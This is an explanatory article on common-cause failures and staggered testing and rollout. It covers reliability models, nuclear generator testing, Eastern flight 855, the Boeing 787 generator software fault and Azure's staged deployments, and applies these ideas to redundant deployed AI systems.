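# Staggered rollout and redundancy against common-cause failure in deployed AI systems

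## Why redundant systems fail together

Redundancy means having more systems than a task needs, so that the task continues when one fails. Nuclear plants have spare emergency generators, airliners can fly with an engine out, and companies that sell access to a language model run copies of it on many servers. This works well as long as the systems fail one at a time. In a common-cause failure, two or more systems fail from one shared cause, close enough in time that none can stand in for another. Operators guard against this partly by staggering, which means doing the same test, repair, restart or update on parallel systems at different times. A mistake then shows up on one system while the others still work.

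Most of the vocabulary comes from reliability engineering, and much of that from nuclear power. IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems in all industries, broadly defines redundancy as "the existence of more than one means of performing a given function". *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2023), a survey of how engineers quantify shared failures, quotes this definition at the start. Under this definition, the second means does not have to be a copy of the first, but in practice it very often is, because copies are cheap.

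Suppose someone sets two alarm clocks, both plugged into the same wall socket. If the buzzer in one clock breaks, the other still rings, but a power cut silences both. The socket is a coupling factor, which is anything that lets one cause affect several systems. Swapping one clock for a battery model would add diversity, which means building redundant systems differently so that they are less likely to share a fault.

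The battery is no help, however, if the owner set both clocks from a watch that was an hour slow. Here the coupling factor is the person who set them, and the useful defence is staggering. Had the owner reset one clock on Sunday evening and the other on Monday evening, the late alarm on Monday morning would have given the watch away, and the second clock would still have been right. (This assumes that the owner noticed.)

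*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022), a study of digital control systems in nuclear plants, distinguishes the cause of a failure from the coupling that spreads it. Its examples of coupling include shared design, hardware, installation, maintenance and surroundings. A common-cause failure needs both a cause and a coupling, so an operator who cannot foresee the cause can still reduce the risk by cutting the coupling.

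### Coincidence and cascade

Two alarm clocks can fail on the same night without a common cause. Their buzzers may break independently, by chance. Or one clock may short-circuit and blow the fuse, cutting power to the other. This is a cascade, in which one failure causes the next.

Computer services also suffer cascades. A server crashes and its traffic moves to the remaining servers. One of those can't carry the extra load and crashes, which increases the load on the rest. Adding servers of the same kind works well against this because it gives each one spare capacity, but it works poorly against a bug in every copy of the software.

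A common-cause failure and a cascade can also occur in the same incident. If a faulty update brings down a third of the servers and their traffic then overloads the rest, the update is the common cause of the early failures and the cascade causes the later ones. An investigator who only counted failed servers at the end would conclude that the update broke them all, and might spend the repair budget on testing updates when spare capacity would have kept two thirds of the servers running.

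### The beta-factor model

When units fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is the product of their separate probabilities. If each standby pump fails to start on one demand in a hundred, two independent pumps fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and three with probability 0.000001. By this calculation, adding enough pumps could achieve almost any level of safety.

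Experience in nuclear plants was less kind. Nearly all the plants' risk assessments have shown shared failures to be significant, according to Govardhan Rao and colleagues, and the main reason why redundant systems were unavailable. In 1974 Karl Fleming, working at the American company General Atomics, proposed a correction with a single new parameter. He split each unit's failures into two kinds. A fraction β strikes all the units together, and the remaining fraction, 1 − β, strikes the unit alone. If Q is the failure probability of one unit, the probability that all of n units fail is approximately

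((1 − β) × Q)ⁿ + β × Q

If each unit fails with probability Q = 0.01, and a fraction β = 0.1 of those failures come from a cause that disables every unit at once, two units fail together with probability 0.009² + 0.001, or about 0.0011. That is about eleven times the probability for independent units, and more than 90% of it comes from the shared cause. A third unit lowers the probability only to 0.009³ + 0.001, or about 0.0010. Extra units shrink only the first term, so the total cannot fall below β × Q, or 0.001.

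The table gives the probability that every unit fails, for units that each fail once in a hundred demands.

| β | Two units | Three units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| 0.999 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

In the bottom row, the spare barely reduces the failure rate. A pair with β = 0.01 fails about a fifth as often as a trio with β = 0.1, so after the second unit, money is usually better spent making the units less alike than buying another.

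The model is simple because it assumes that all units have the same failure probability, that each failure is either entirely shared or confined to one unit, and that a shared cause always disables the whole group. The last assumption is the least realistic, since a flood may reach two pumps out of four. Govardhan Rao and colleagues report that the model predicts well for pairs but underestimates the reliability of larger groups. They found 20 versions of it in the literature, several of which add parameters to correct this problem.

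One repair, which Duško Kančev and Marko Čepin published in 2012, lets a unit belong to several groups at once, each with its own β. Shorthill and colleagues illustrate the need for it with three components that all share the same procedures, while only two share a location. Suppose, for illustration, that shared procedures account for a β of 0.05 and a shared room for another 0.05, with Q still at 0.01. Two units in the room then fail together with probability 0.0011. Adding a third unit in the same room lowers the probability that all the units fail together only to 0.0010, but putting it in another building lowers that probability to about 0.0005, because the third unit then shares only the procedures with the other two.

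### Where β comes from

Engineers would like to estimate β as the fraction of recorded unit failures that were shared, but new systems have no such records. Estimating β for software is hard even in the nuclear industry, where Shorthill and colleagues give the shortage of operating data as one of their two reasons for writing the paper.

Without records, engineers rely on checklists that experts fill in, and the results depend on how the checklist combines its scores. One method rates 19 defences, such as maintenance and functional diversity, from 0 to 1, where lower is stronger, and multiplies the ratings to get β. Shorthill and colleagues point out that this lets one good defence hide many bad ones. A system with 18 nearly worthless defences, rated 0.99 each, and one good one, rated 0.1, gets a β of 0.083.

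The researchers prefer to adapt a method by R. A. Humphreys that adds up scores under eight headings. In the original hardware version, even the worst possible answers give a β of no more than 0.3. The researchers raise that ceiling to 0.999 for software, because redundant controllers with identical programs contain identical coding errors. They also replace the heading for physical separation with one for the similarity of the inputs. This makes sense for programs, because two copies in different buildings that read the same sensor will receive the same awkward reading at the same moment. The researchers chose the 0.999 limit rather than deriving it from observed failures, but it seems a fair guess at how little a second copy protects against a bug.

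Analysts can overestimate or underestimate β. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warn that modelling uncertainties could, in some cases, lead analysts to overestimate the potential for shared failure. Commercial pressure favours low estimates. Govardhan Rao and colleagues observe that companies tend to start with the cautious method in IEC 61508 and leave it once they have data, since a less cautious estimate means fewer safety requirements and lower costs. The data may fully justify the change, but the incentive is still a reason to ask how someone arrived at a low β.

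### What parallel AI systems share

The same questions apply to deployed AI systems, where "parallel units" can mean several arrangements. The most common is a pool of servers that all run the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine a model's behaviour. Another is a fleet of driverless cars running the same software. A service may also keep a backup model for when the main one is down, or have a second model check the first one's output before anyone acts on it.

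A system can be redundant for one purpose and not for another. A fleet of driverless cars is redundant as a taxi service, because another car can collect the passenger when one is in the garage. But if a car fails to brake at a junction, no other car can brake for it. Similarly, a pool of servers protects well against a crash, because another server can take over the request, but poorly against a wrong answer, because that server runs the same weights and will probably give the same answer. Many language models generate text partly at random, so a second attempt may correct an occasional mistake, but it will rarely correct one that the model makes nearly every time.

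How much a spare or a checker is worth depends on what it shares with the system it is meant to cover:

- Weights. Every copy of a model has every error that training left in it.
- Training data. Two companies' models have different weights, but may have learned from many of the same web pages, with the same falsehoods and the same gaps.
- The system prompt, which is the standing instruction that an operator places ahead of each conversation. One badly chosen sentence can alter the behaviour of all copies at once, and of the backup model too if it receives the same text.
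- Serving code, the software that passes inputs to the model and turns the results into text. A bug here can spoil the output of a perfectly good model.
- Hardware, including chips, data centres and power supply. Unrelated models in one data centre go dark together.
- The input stream. If a document is misleading, a checker that reads the same document may be misled along with the model it checks.

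The servers in a pool typically share the first four and often the fifth, but each handles its own users' requests. A checker from another company has its own weights and probably its own serving code, but it must process the same input as the model it checks, and the two models' training data may overlap heavily. Two systems have correlated errors when they err on the same inputs more often than they would if their errors were independent. Even programs that separate teams wrote independently have had correlated errors.

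A pair of AI systems therefore has no single β. For two servers with the same weights in different cities, β may be small for power cuts and close to 1 for an error in the weights. The version of Fleming's model with several groups, each with its own β, fits this better than the original. But the model was made for pumps, which either start or do not, whereas a language model's failures are mostly bad answers among good ones, and nobody can count a bad answer until someone recognises it.

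### Changes, and faults already present

According to Shorthill and colleagues, software fails when a trigger, some operating condition, activates a hidden defect. A latent fault is one that is present but has no visible effect until such a condition occurs. A redundant spare can take over if it lacks the fault or does not encounter the trigger. In one of their examples, a maintenance procedure shuts down half of a system, so a trigger that occurs during the work affects only the half that is running.

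Staggering an update limits the damage if the change is faulty. In software, this is usually done through a staged rollout, in which the operator releases a change to a growing share of systems or users and checks the results before each increase. The first small share is called the canary, and the waiting period at each stage is the soak time. If the canary shows problems, the operator can order a rollback to the previous version or configuration. A fault caught at the 1% stage has reached only 1% of the systems. Staggering an update does not help with a latent fault that every unit has had since installation, because no unit gets the fault before the others, but staggered testing can reveal such a fault sooner.

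Staged rollout depends on the detection delay, the time between a fault's first effect and the operator recognising it. If this delay is longer than the soak time, the change advances to the next stage before anyone finds the fault, and the stages only slow its spread. Operators notice an update that crashes machines within minutes, but one that raises a model's rate of wrong answers from 1.0% to 1.1% is far harder to detect. At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, distinguishing those rates takes about 160,000 graded answers from each version, and for many tasks nobody grades the answers.

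Redundancy offers little protection against a bad change that goes to every unit at once, because the spare receives it too. During a staged rollout, the systems still waiting for the update are a backup without the new version's faults. This small amount of diversity requires no extra resources, but it disappears when the last stage is complete. An operator can prolong it by leaving the backup on the old version for a few more weeks, but the backup may then lack a security fix when it has to take over.

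## Nuclear plants: testing safety equipment at staggered times

A nuclear reactor needs electricity for its cooling pumps even after it has shut down, because the fuel keeps producing heat. If the plant loses its connection to the grid, emergency diesel generators have to start and supply that power. The generators are idle almost all the time, so a stuck fuel valve or a flat starting battery may go unnoticed until someone tries to start the engine. Plant staff therefore start each generator regularly as a test, often monthly, and repair any faults they find.

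A plant has two or more trains, which are parallel sets of safety equipment, typically each with its own generator. Under sequential testing, which American papers call non-staggered testing, staff test all the trains in one session. Under staggered testing, they test each train just as often but spread the tests over the interval, so a plant with two trains and a monthly interval tests one train every two weeks. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) explains that US plants stagger the tests of their diesel generators so that backup power remains available while staff test one of them.

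### How long a shared fault stays hidden

Suppose that a common-cause fault disables all m trains at once, that such faults arise at a constant rate of λ per hour, and that staff test each train every T hours. Under sequential testing, a fault stays hidden for between zero and T hours, depending on how soon the next test session comes, so the average is T/2. Under staggered testing, staff test one train every T/m hours, and any test can reveal the fault, so the average is T/(2m).

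Unavailability is the fraction of time that the equipment would not work if needed. For a rare fault, it is roughly the fault rate λ multiplied by the average time the fault stays hidden, which gives λT/2 for sequential testing and λT/(2m) for staggered testing. With two trains, λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour (about one fault in 114 years) and T = 720 hours, staggering the tests cuts the average hidden time from 360 hours to 180 and unavailability from 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Testing both trains together every 360 hours would give the same reduction but require twice as many tests.

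Staggering also makes it less likely that two unrelated faults overlap, because the trains are never both at the end of their test intervals. If each of two trains develops independent faults at a rate of μ per hour, the average probability that both are down falls by 37.5%, from μ²T²/3 to 5μ²T²/24.

The tests have to be spaced fairly evenly. If staff test one of the two trains on the first of the month and the other a day later, a shared fault still stays hidden for 337 hours on average. Spacing the tests a week apart lowers the average to 231 hours and achieves more than two thirds of the possible reduction.

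Testing components in groups also reduces the benefit of staggering. *Time Dependent Analysis with Common Cause Failure Events in RiskSpectrum* (Krcal and Bäckström, 2014), a paper on risk-analysis software, gives the example of two trains with two identical components in each. Staff test both components of one train together, and later both components of the other. Applying the staggered formula for a group of four would give an average hidden time of T/8 for a fault in all four components, but the real figure is T/4.

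### What the test must find, and what must follow it

Staggered testing does not help if the test cannot reveal the fault. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the example of motor-operated valves that work in a test but jam in real use, when the pressure difference across them is large. Every train may pass its monthly test even though none of the valves would open in an emergency. After the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its feedwater supply in 1985, investigators recommended testing safety systems under conditions as close as practical to those of an accident. But staff cannot recreate many of those conditions in a working plant, and tests on prototypes are expensive.

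When one train fails its test, staff also have to check the others promptly, or the benefit of staggering can be lost. Suppose a plant has three trains and needs two of them, and a shared fault disables all three. Without a follow-up check, staff find the fault in one train after T/6 on average, repair that train, and find the fault in the next one T/3 later. The plant therefore has too few working trains for T/2 on average, the same as under sequential testing.

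Where one train is enough, the first repair restores the safety function, but the plant then depends on a single train, without anyone knowing, until the next scheduled test. The operating rules for US diesel generators address this by requiring follow-up on the other generator within 24 hours, according to Degonish. For equipment outside those rules, each plant chooses its own scheme, and some may stagger tests without any follow-up.

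### Mistakes made during a test

A test can also cause a shared failure. A technician who calibrates pressure sensors against a faulty gauge may set the sensors in every train wrongly in one afternoon. *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, a paper by Stott, Britton and colleagues on how NASA should use nuclear methods, points out that staggered tests may involve different operators, which makes one person's error less likely to affect every train.

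Staggering tests also gives staff time to notice a mistake before they repeat it, but this helps only if they find the mistake before the next train's test. Suppose staff miscalibrate the first train on day 0 and are due to calibrate the second on day 15. If an alarm or a colleague exposes the error on day 3, staff can avoid repeating it on the second train. If nothing exposes the error until the first train's next test on day 30, the same technician may already have miscalibrated the second train with the same gauge. In that case, staggering only delayed the shared fault by 15 days.

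### The alpha-factor model

In the beta-factor model, every shared failure disables the whole group. American nuclear analysts mostly use the alpha-factor model, which Ali Mosleh and colleagues introduced in 1985. It allows for shared failures that disable only some of the units. In a group of similar units, αₖ is the fraction of failure events that disable exactly k units. If 98 of 100 recorded events in pairs of generators disabled one generator and the other two disabled both, then α₁ = 0.98 and α₂ = 0.02.

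Let Qₜ be the total failure probability of one unit, and Qₖ the probability that one cause disables a particular set of k units and no others. NUREG/CR-5485, the NRC's 1998 guide to modelling common-cause failures, has a formula for each test scheme:

Sequential: Qₖ = k / C(m − 1, k − 1) × (αₖ / αₜ) × Qₜ

Staggered: Qₖ = 1 / C(m − 1, k − 1) × αₖ × Qₜ

Here αₜ = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ, the average number of units that fail per event. C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of sets of k units that include a given unit. In a group of three, for example, generator A belongs to two pairs, AB and AC, so the formula divides A's share of double failures between them. The sequential formula includes the factor k because an event that disables k units counts as one event but k unit failures.

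For a pair of generators, the probability that a shared cause disables both is 2α₂Qₜ/(1 + α₂) in the sequential formula and α₂Qₜ in the staggered one. With α₂ = 0.02 and Qₜ = 0.002, the probabilities are about 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ and 4.0 × 10⁻⁵. The first is nearly twice the second, much as the average hidden time of T/2 is twice T/4.

### A safer plant or a different count?

The similarity of the ratios is a little misleading, because the staggered formula comes from counting tests. If staff test trains A, B and C in one session, each possible shared failure has one chance to appear. If they test the trains on separate days, a successful test of A rules out a failure of AB, AC or ABC, and a successful test of B rules out a failure of AB, BC or ABC. Over a full round, staff check for each double failure twice and for the triple failure three times. The analyst therefore divides the number of k-unit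 failures by k times as many chances as with same-session testing.

Suppose plants recorded two double failures in 1,000 test rounds on pairs of generators. If they tested the generators sequentially, the estimated probability of a double failure per opportunity is 2/1,000, or 0.002. If they staggered the tests, it is 2/2,000, or 0.001.

Whether a plant with the lower figure is safer depends on how the fault arises. Corrosion that slowly attacks both idle engines causes the same number of faults per year under either schedule, but staggered tests find them in half the time, so the lower figure reflects a real gain. If both engines instead share a weak part that is equally likely to break at every start, staggering the tests doesn't make it less likely to break in an emergency. Plants with staggered tests record this failure twice as often because each round gives it two chances to appear,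 and halving the figure only corrects for this.

Krcal and Bäckström analyse faults that build up over time. Their software follows the actual test dates and treats each successful test of a component as proof that no shared failure involving it exists at that moment. The average probability of a failure shared by k components then falls by up to a factor of k. They warn analysts against also using the staggered formula in this calculation, since that counts the benefit of staggering twice. For a pair of generators, it would cut the estimated probability to about a quarter, when staggering can at most halve it.

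Even if it is taken only once, the credit may be too generous. Under this method, a successful test of generator A also lowers the estimated failure probability of generator B, which nobody has tested. In four of the five sets of parameters that Krcal and Bäckström give, this effect lowers a component's average failure probability by between 3.3% and 6.5%. In the fifth, which has the most shared failures, the reduction is 21.7%. A more cautious analyst could keep each component's total failure probability constant and move some of it from shared failures to individual ones. Krcal and Bäckström leave open when each approach is reasonable.

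Estimates based on the generator records depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions. Degonish combines a prior, a starting estimate drawn from many kinds of equipment, with US data on generators failing to start, and uses a total failure probability of 2.22 × 10⁻³ per generator. The table gives the resulting probability that a shared cause stops both generators in a pair from starting.

| Assumed source of the failure records | Sequential formula | Staggered formula |
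|---|---|---|
| Sequential tests | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Staggered tests | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

(For the sequential formula, Degonish prints values half as large as these, apparently because the factor k = 2 dropped out of the calculation. The table restores it.)

Each row uses an α₂ estimated to suit its formula, so the choice of formula matters less than the assumption about how the recorded tests were scheduled. Without the prior, both formulas would give 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ for records from sequential tests and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for records from staggered tests. An analyst can go wrong by putting a published α₂ into whichever formula matches the plant's present test schedule, because that changes the assumption about how other plants collected their data, possibly decades ago.

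According to Stott and colleagues, NASA's Constellation programme, which was to return astronauts to the Moon, required its analysts to use the alpha-factor model. The analysts couldn't agree on which test scheme to assume, so the programme let each hardware team choose, and the teams used generic factors from nuclear plants. When analysts compared two designs, the one assumed to have staggered tests came out safer before they had considered any difference in the hardware. The researchers call this benefit an artefact of the model and advise NASA to use the sequential formula whatever the actual test schedule.

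This goes too far as a general verdict on staggered testing, since finding a fault sooner helps when faults build up in idle equipment. But it seems right for NASA, whose test schedules had no effect on how nuclear plants gathered their records. Stott and colleagues also note that the model leaves out the benefit of having different operators run the tests. To estimate that benefit, an analyst would have to study the causes of past failures one by one.

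Degonish recommends a similar default for nuclear plants. Analysts should always use the sequential formula and treat the general failure records as if they came from sequential tests. They should lower α₂ only where they can show that the records came from staggered tests, as with diesel generators.

### How much common-cause failures matter

Shared failures of diesel generators are rare. The data that Degonish uses, from 2008 to 2015, contain about 497 independent failures (to start, to take up the load or to keep running) and only six shared events. But if generators failed only independently, both generators in a pair with the failure probability above would fail to start about five times in a million demands. The estimates in the table are four to eight times as high.

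These estimates are based on very little evidence. Only one of the six events was a failure to start, and a second would have raised the estimate of α₂ by about two thirds. Analysts have to convert records from plants with more than two generators before using them. In one event, two of four generators failed. Four generators form six possible pairs, so this event counts as one sixth of a double failure at a plant with two generators. For failures to take up the load, nearly three quarters of the double failures used in the estimate come from the prior, not from generator records.

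Collecting the records also takes judgement. According to the NRC, staff at Idaho National Laboratory search plants' failure reports for shared events. Stott and colleagues add that the database does not include the number of tests, so analysts have to estimate it from plant records. They also say that deciding whether failures close together in time had a common cause is partly a matter of opinion.

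In a 1992 evaluation, NRC staff took risk models of five entire US plants, set the probability of every common-cause failure to zero, and recalculated how often the reactor core would be damaged.

| Plant | Core damage per reactor-year | Without common-cause failures | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surry | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 33.6% |
| Sequoyah | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 19.9% |
| Peach Bottom | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 11.6% |
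| Grand Gulf | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 41.2% |
| LaSalle | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 59.4% |

The average reduction was 33.8%. These results come from models, not counts of accidents. The staff noted that they could be too high, because no plant could eliminate every common cause, or too low, because the models left out some causes and systems. To estimate how much countermeasures would reduce the risk to the public, the staff assumed that the countermeasures would remove half of the common-cause contribution. One proposal was for plants to track the dates of equipment failures, because failures that cluster in time suggest a common cause.

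When a generator fails because of poor maintenance, the NRC has to judge how serious the lapse was. Plant owners have often argued that the other generators were never at risk because they passed later tests or had different parts. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) rejects both arguments. The 24-hour check is useful because a successful test shows that the second generator works now. But the NRC is assessing how likely the same lapse was to disable both generators, and a bad maintenance programme could have done so even if the second one kept working this time.

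### Digital safety systems

Modern plants may use digital protection systems, which read the plant's sensors and start emergency equipment automatically. Their redundant channels often run the same program, so they share any errors in it. Staggered tests can reveal a failed circuit board in one channel, but if the routine test inputs don't trigger a programming error, every channel will pass.

For this reason, US policy on digital systems relies mainly on diversity. Under a 1993 NRC policy, an applicant must work through the accidents in the plant's safety analysis as if a shared software fault had disabled the protection system. If the plant would lose a safety function, the applicant must provide a different means of performing it that the same fault is unlikely to disable. The control room also needs manual controls that are independent of the software. In 2023 the NRC began allowing applicants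 to use a risk analysis to justify measures other than diversity.

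## Aircraft: the same repair on three engines and the same restart on four generators

Airlines, like nuclear plants, have to guard against repeated maintenance mistakes and shared programming errors. In 1983, a mistake during one night's maintenance stopped all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet over the sea. In 2015, US regulators warned that a software counter in the Boeing 787 could shut off all four main generators at once.

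### Flight 855

Each engine of Eastern's Lockheed L-1011 had its own oil supply, so a leak in one could not drain the others. Each also had a master chip detector, a magnetic probe in the oil line that caught metal particles, a sign of damage inside the engine. Two ring-shaped seals kept oil from escaping around the probe. Either seal was enough on its own, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984). The night before Flight 855, mechanics replaced the detectors on all three engines without fitting any seals.

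Flight 855 left Miami for Nassau at 8:56 on 5 May 1983 with 172 people on board. At 9:15 the warning light for low oil pressure in engine 2 came on. The captain shut that engine down and turned back to Miami, where the weather was better. Eight minutes later, the gauges for all three engines showed no oil. The crew thought the gauges were wrong, because three engines could hardly run out of oil at once. The captain later put the odds at "one in millions". The crew looked for a shared cause in the instruments rather than the engines, and asked maintenance staff whether the gauges had a common power supply.

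Engine 3 stopped at 9:28 and engine 1 at 9:33. The aircraft glided for five minutes while the cabin crew prepared the passengers for a landing in the sea. The captain managed to restart engine 2 at about 4,000 feet, and the aircraft landed at Miami at 9:46 with no injuries.

Engine 2 had leaked oil like the others. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984) points out that after the landing it held about three quarts, less than either of the engines that had stopped. It still worked because the crew had shut it down before the lack of oil could do serious damage, and the fault did it little harm during the 23 minutes it was an idle spare.

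### How the engines became coupled

The engines ran independently in flight, but their maintenance relied on the same instructions, stock of parts and test. The two mechanics who did the work normally took detectors from a cabinet in the foreman's office, and these already had seals on them. The written procedure required the mechanics to fit new seals themselves. They routinely signed that they had, but each believed that the day shift or a technician had already done it.

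That night the cabinet was empty, so one mechanic drew three detectors from the stock room, which he had never done before. The detectors came in sealed plastic with tags marking them ready for service, but they had no seals. He fitted two of them to engines 1 and 3, working by feel in poor light. His colleague fitted the third to engine 2, in the tail, and neither of them checked for seals.

The mechanics then tested for leaks by turning each engine with its starter, which builds up oil pressure. The procedure did not specify how long to do this. The mechanics turned each engine for about 10 seconds and saw no oil, but Eastern later found that a leak took about 20 seconds to show. The NTSB concluded that a properly defined test would have exposed the mistake.

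Eastern estimated that its mechanics had changed more than 100,000 detectors since October 1981. In that time, 14 detectors are known to have caused a loss of oil. Eleven did so in earlier incidents, apparently one engine at a time, and the other three were on flight 855. If these faults had occurred independently, the chance of three on one aircraft in at least one of the roughly 33,000 maintenance visits would have been about one in 11 million. Three of the 14 failures had a shared cause, which gives a β of about 0.2 in the beta-factor model. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single shared event.

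Eastern had already had 12 similar incidents in 20 months, including one in September 1981. Eight of them led to an engine shutdown, and in each case the other two engines kept working. Eastern blamed the individual mechanic each time, and the inspector from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, agreed. The airline had revised its procedure in December 1981 and posted training material about it on a notice board, but neither mechanic who worked on flight 855 had read the material. The NTSB criticised the FAA for treating the incidents as unconnected.

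After several engine failures, the manufacturer, Rolls-Royce, had advised airlines in September 1981 to inspect the detectors every 25 flight-hours instead of every 250. Eastern had been inspecting them about every 90 hours and switched to every 22. Mechanics then found engine damage sooner, but they also opened the oil systems of all three engines about four times as often.

### Limits on dual maintenance

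Dual maintenance means doing the same work on similar systems, such as both engines of a twin-engine aircraft, during one maintenance visit. The US limits on it are part of the rules that the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) introduced for flights far from an adequate airport. These limits would not have covered flight 855, which was due to take 37 minutes.

Some twin-engine aircraft are permitted to fly ocean routes on which an engine failure could leave them flying for three hours on the other engine. For these aircraft, the FAA set a design target of no more than 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. At that rate, the chance that the remaining engine also stops during the three hours is about 6 in 100,000 if the failures are independent. If a mechanic has left the seals out of both engines, the second failure is close to certain.

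The rules therefore make separate maintenance visits the norm. The FAA's *Air carrier certification and operations*, a correction notice issued the month after the rules, covers the exceptions. An airline may work on both systems in one visit if a different technician does each, or if a second qualified person directly supervises one technician doing both. In either case, a qualified person must also carry out a verification test afterwards on the ground, and in flight if the airline's programme requires it. The FAA issued the correction because the original wording would have forced airlines to schedule a separate visit for every system.

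Servicing the engines at separate visits protects against anything that goes wrong in one session, including a bad batch of parts, if the fault shows before the next session. With a check every 22 flight-hours, Eastern could have spaced the three engines about seven flight-hours apart. The fault on flight 855 would have shown in that time, because the engines without seals stopped within about 40 minutes of take-off. Even an engine missing its whole detector, which leaks more slowly because a valve closes the hole, gave a warning after about five hours. A worn seal might have leaked too slowly to show in time.

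Spacing the work, with a check every seven hours, would also have required many more stops at Eastern's maintenance stations. The airline did these checks overnight at only five stations, and some aircraft flew for up to 40 hours before reaching one.

The UK's Civil Aviation Authority relies mainly on assigning different technicians, which protects against one person's slip or bad habit. Its *AMC M.A.402(g) Performance of maintenance* advises organisations to plan different people for identical tasks on different systems when a failure could affect safety, and to have the work reinspected if only one person is available. But on flight 855 two people made the same mistake, because they had the same parts and the same false belief. A third mechanic would probably have made it too. Supervision has a similar weakness. The general foreman on that shift knew of no mechanic who routinely replaced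 the seals.

A verification test can expose a fault no matter who caused it, but only if that fault affects the test result, as with the valves in nuclear plants. After the accident, Eastern required mechanics to turn each engine for at least 30 seconds. It also began supplying the seals in a separate packet, so mechanics could no longer assume someone else had fitted them. When the NTSB issued its report ten months later, Eastern had had no more in-flight engine shutdowns from badly installed detectors.

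### The Boeing 787's generator control units

The 787 has two generators on each of its two engines. Each generator has its own control unit, but all four units run the same software. In laboratory tests, Boeing found that a counter in this software overflows (passes the largest number it can hold) after 248 days of continuous power. The unit then enters a failsafe mode and its generator stops supplying power. If all four units were switched on at the same time, all four generators stop at once, even in flight. The FAA described the fault in the Federal Register (2015) in an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition, and warned that losing all alternating-current power could lead to loss of control of the aircraft.

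The length of time suggests that a counter overflowed. A signed 32-bit counter overflows after 2³¹ steps. If it counts hundredths of a second, that takes 2³¹ / (100 × 86,400), or about 248.6 days.

Each unit fails 248 days after its restart, so restarting the units at different times would separate their failures by the same intervals. Units restarted on days 0, 30, 60 and 90 would fail on days 248, 278, 308 and 338. After the first failure, the crew could land with three generators working, and mechanics would have 30 days to restart the other units.

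The gap between restarts has to be longer than a flight. If mechanics restarted the four units an hour apart, all four could still fail within three hours, during one ocean crossing. Someone also has to act on the first failure, because otherwise all four units will have failed by day 338.

Staggering does not change the counter, so it does not reduce the total number of failures. If an aircraft stays powered all year and mechanics restart each unit only after it fails, each unit fails about 1.5 times a year. That makes about six unit failures per aircraft, whether the units fail one at a time or all four at once.

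The FAA instead ordered airlines to switch off all electrical power on each 787 at least every 120 days, which it estimated would take one hour of work and cost $85. This prevents the failures instead of separating them, because no counter gets halfway to its limit. An airline that missed one restart would still have eight days to spare.

But restarting everything at once keeps the four counters synchronized, so safety depends entirely on restarts being done on schedule. If the design allows separate restarts, an airline could restart two units on day 0 and the other two on day 60, then repeat each restart every 120 days. If its mechanics later forgot all the restarts, the two pairs would fail 60 days apart. However, any complete power-off would synchronize all four counters again.

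The lasting repair was new software. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) gave airlines 12 months from 20 November 2018 to install it in all six of an aircraft's generator control units (four main and two others). Some aircraft could therefore fly with the faulty counter for more than four years after the first directive, and airlines had to continue the regular power-offs until all six units had the new software.

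### Faults from work and faults already there

Mechanics introduced the fault on flight 855 when they serviced all three engines in one night. If they had serviced only engine 1, engines 2 and 3 would have kept their old detectors, with seals that had worked on the previous flight. Staggering can keep such an error off some of the units and give the operator a chance to learn from the first failure before anyone works on the next unit. If Eastern had again blamed the mechanic and changed nothing, staggering might have produced three flights with one failed engine each, which would still have been much safer than one flight with three failed engines.

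Every generator control unit on the 787 had the same latent fault from the start, so no aircraft had a fault-free unit as a backup. Staggered restarts can only spread the failures out in time. But the new software could introduce its own errors, so a staged rollout makes sense for it.

Staggered restarts work on the 787 only because each counter measures the time since its own unit was turned on. If the software failed on a particular calendar date, every unit would fail on that date, however the airline had spaced the restarts. Staggering would also not help with a fault in an AI model that is triggered by a particular phrase, since users can send that phrase to every copy on the same day.

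## Microsoft Azure: how a staged rollout is run and stopped

Cloud companies change their systems much faster than airlines, which can leave days between working on one engine and the next. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 300 rollouts a day at Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service. Azure uses software, also called Gandalf, to monitor these rollouts and stop the bad ones.

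### From the canary to the last region

Engineers test every update before release, but some faults appear only with the hardware, software versions and workloads of real customers. Azure therefore releases each update in a fixed order, through a staging environment, a canary and a pilot, then to a lightly used region, a busier one, half of the paired regions and finally the other half. Azure pairs many of its regions so that customers can keep a backup in the second region. Updating one region in each pair first leaves the other on the old version for a while.

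Microsoft calls the soak time "bake time" and tries to make it long enough to catch most of the faults that testing missed. Only a little over 20% of rollouts last longer than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. Most of the others would finish before a fault that takes a day to appear caused any trouble.

### Finding the change responsible

Each component has a watchdog, a small program that looks for known faults. Watchdogs tend to miss faults that are minor in each group of servers but serious across the whole service, and faults that a change to one component causes in another. Gandalf looks for these faults by combining data on crashes, reboots, failed requests and performance across all of Azure with a record of when each update reached each machine.

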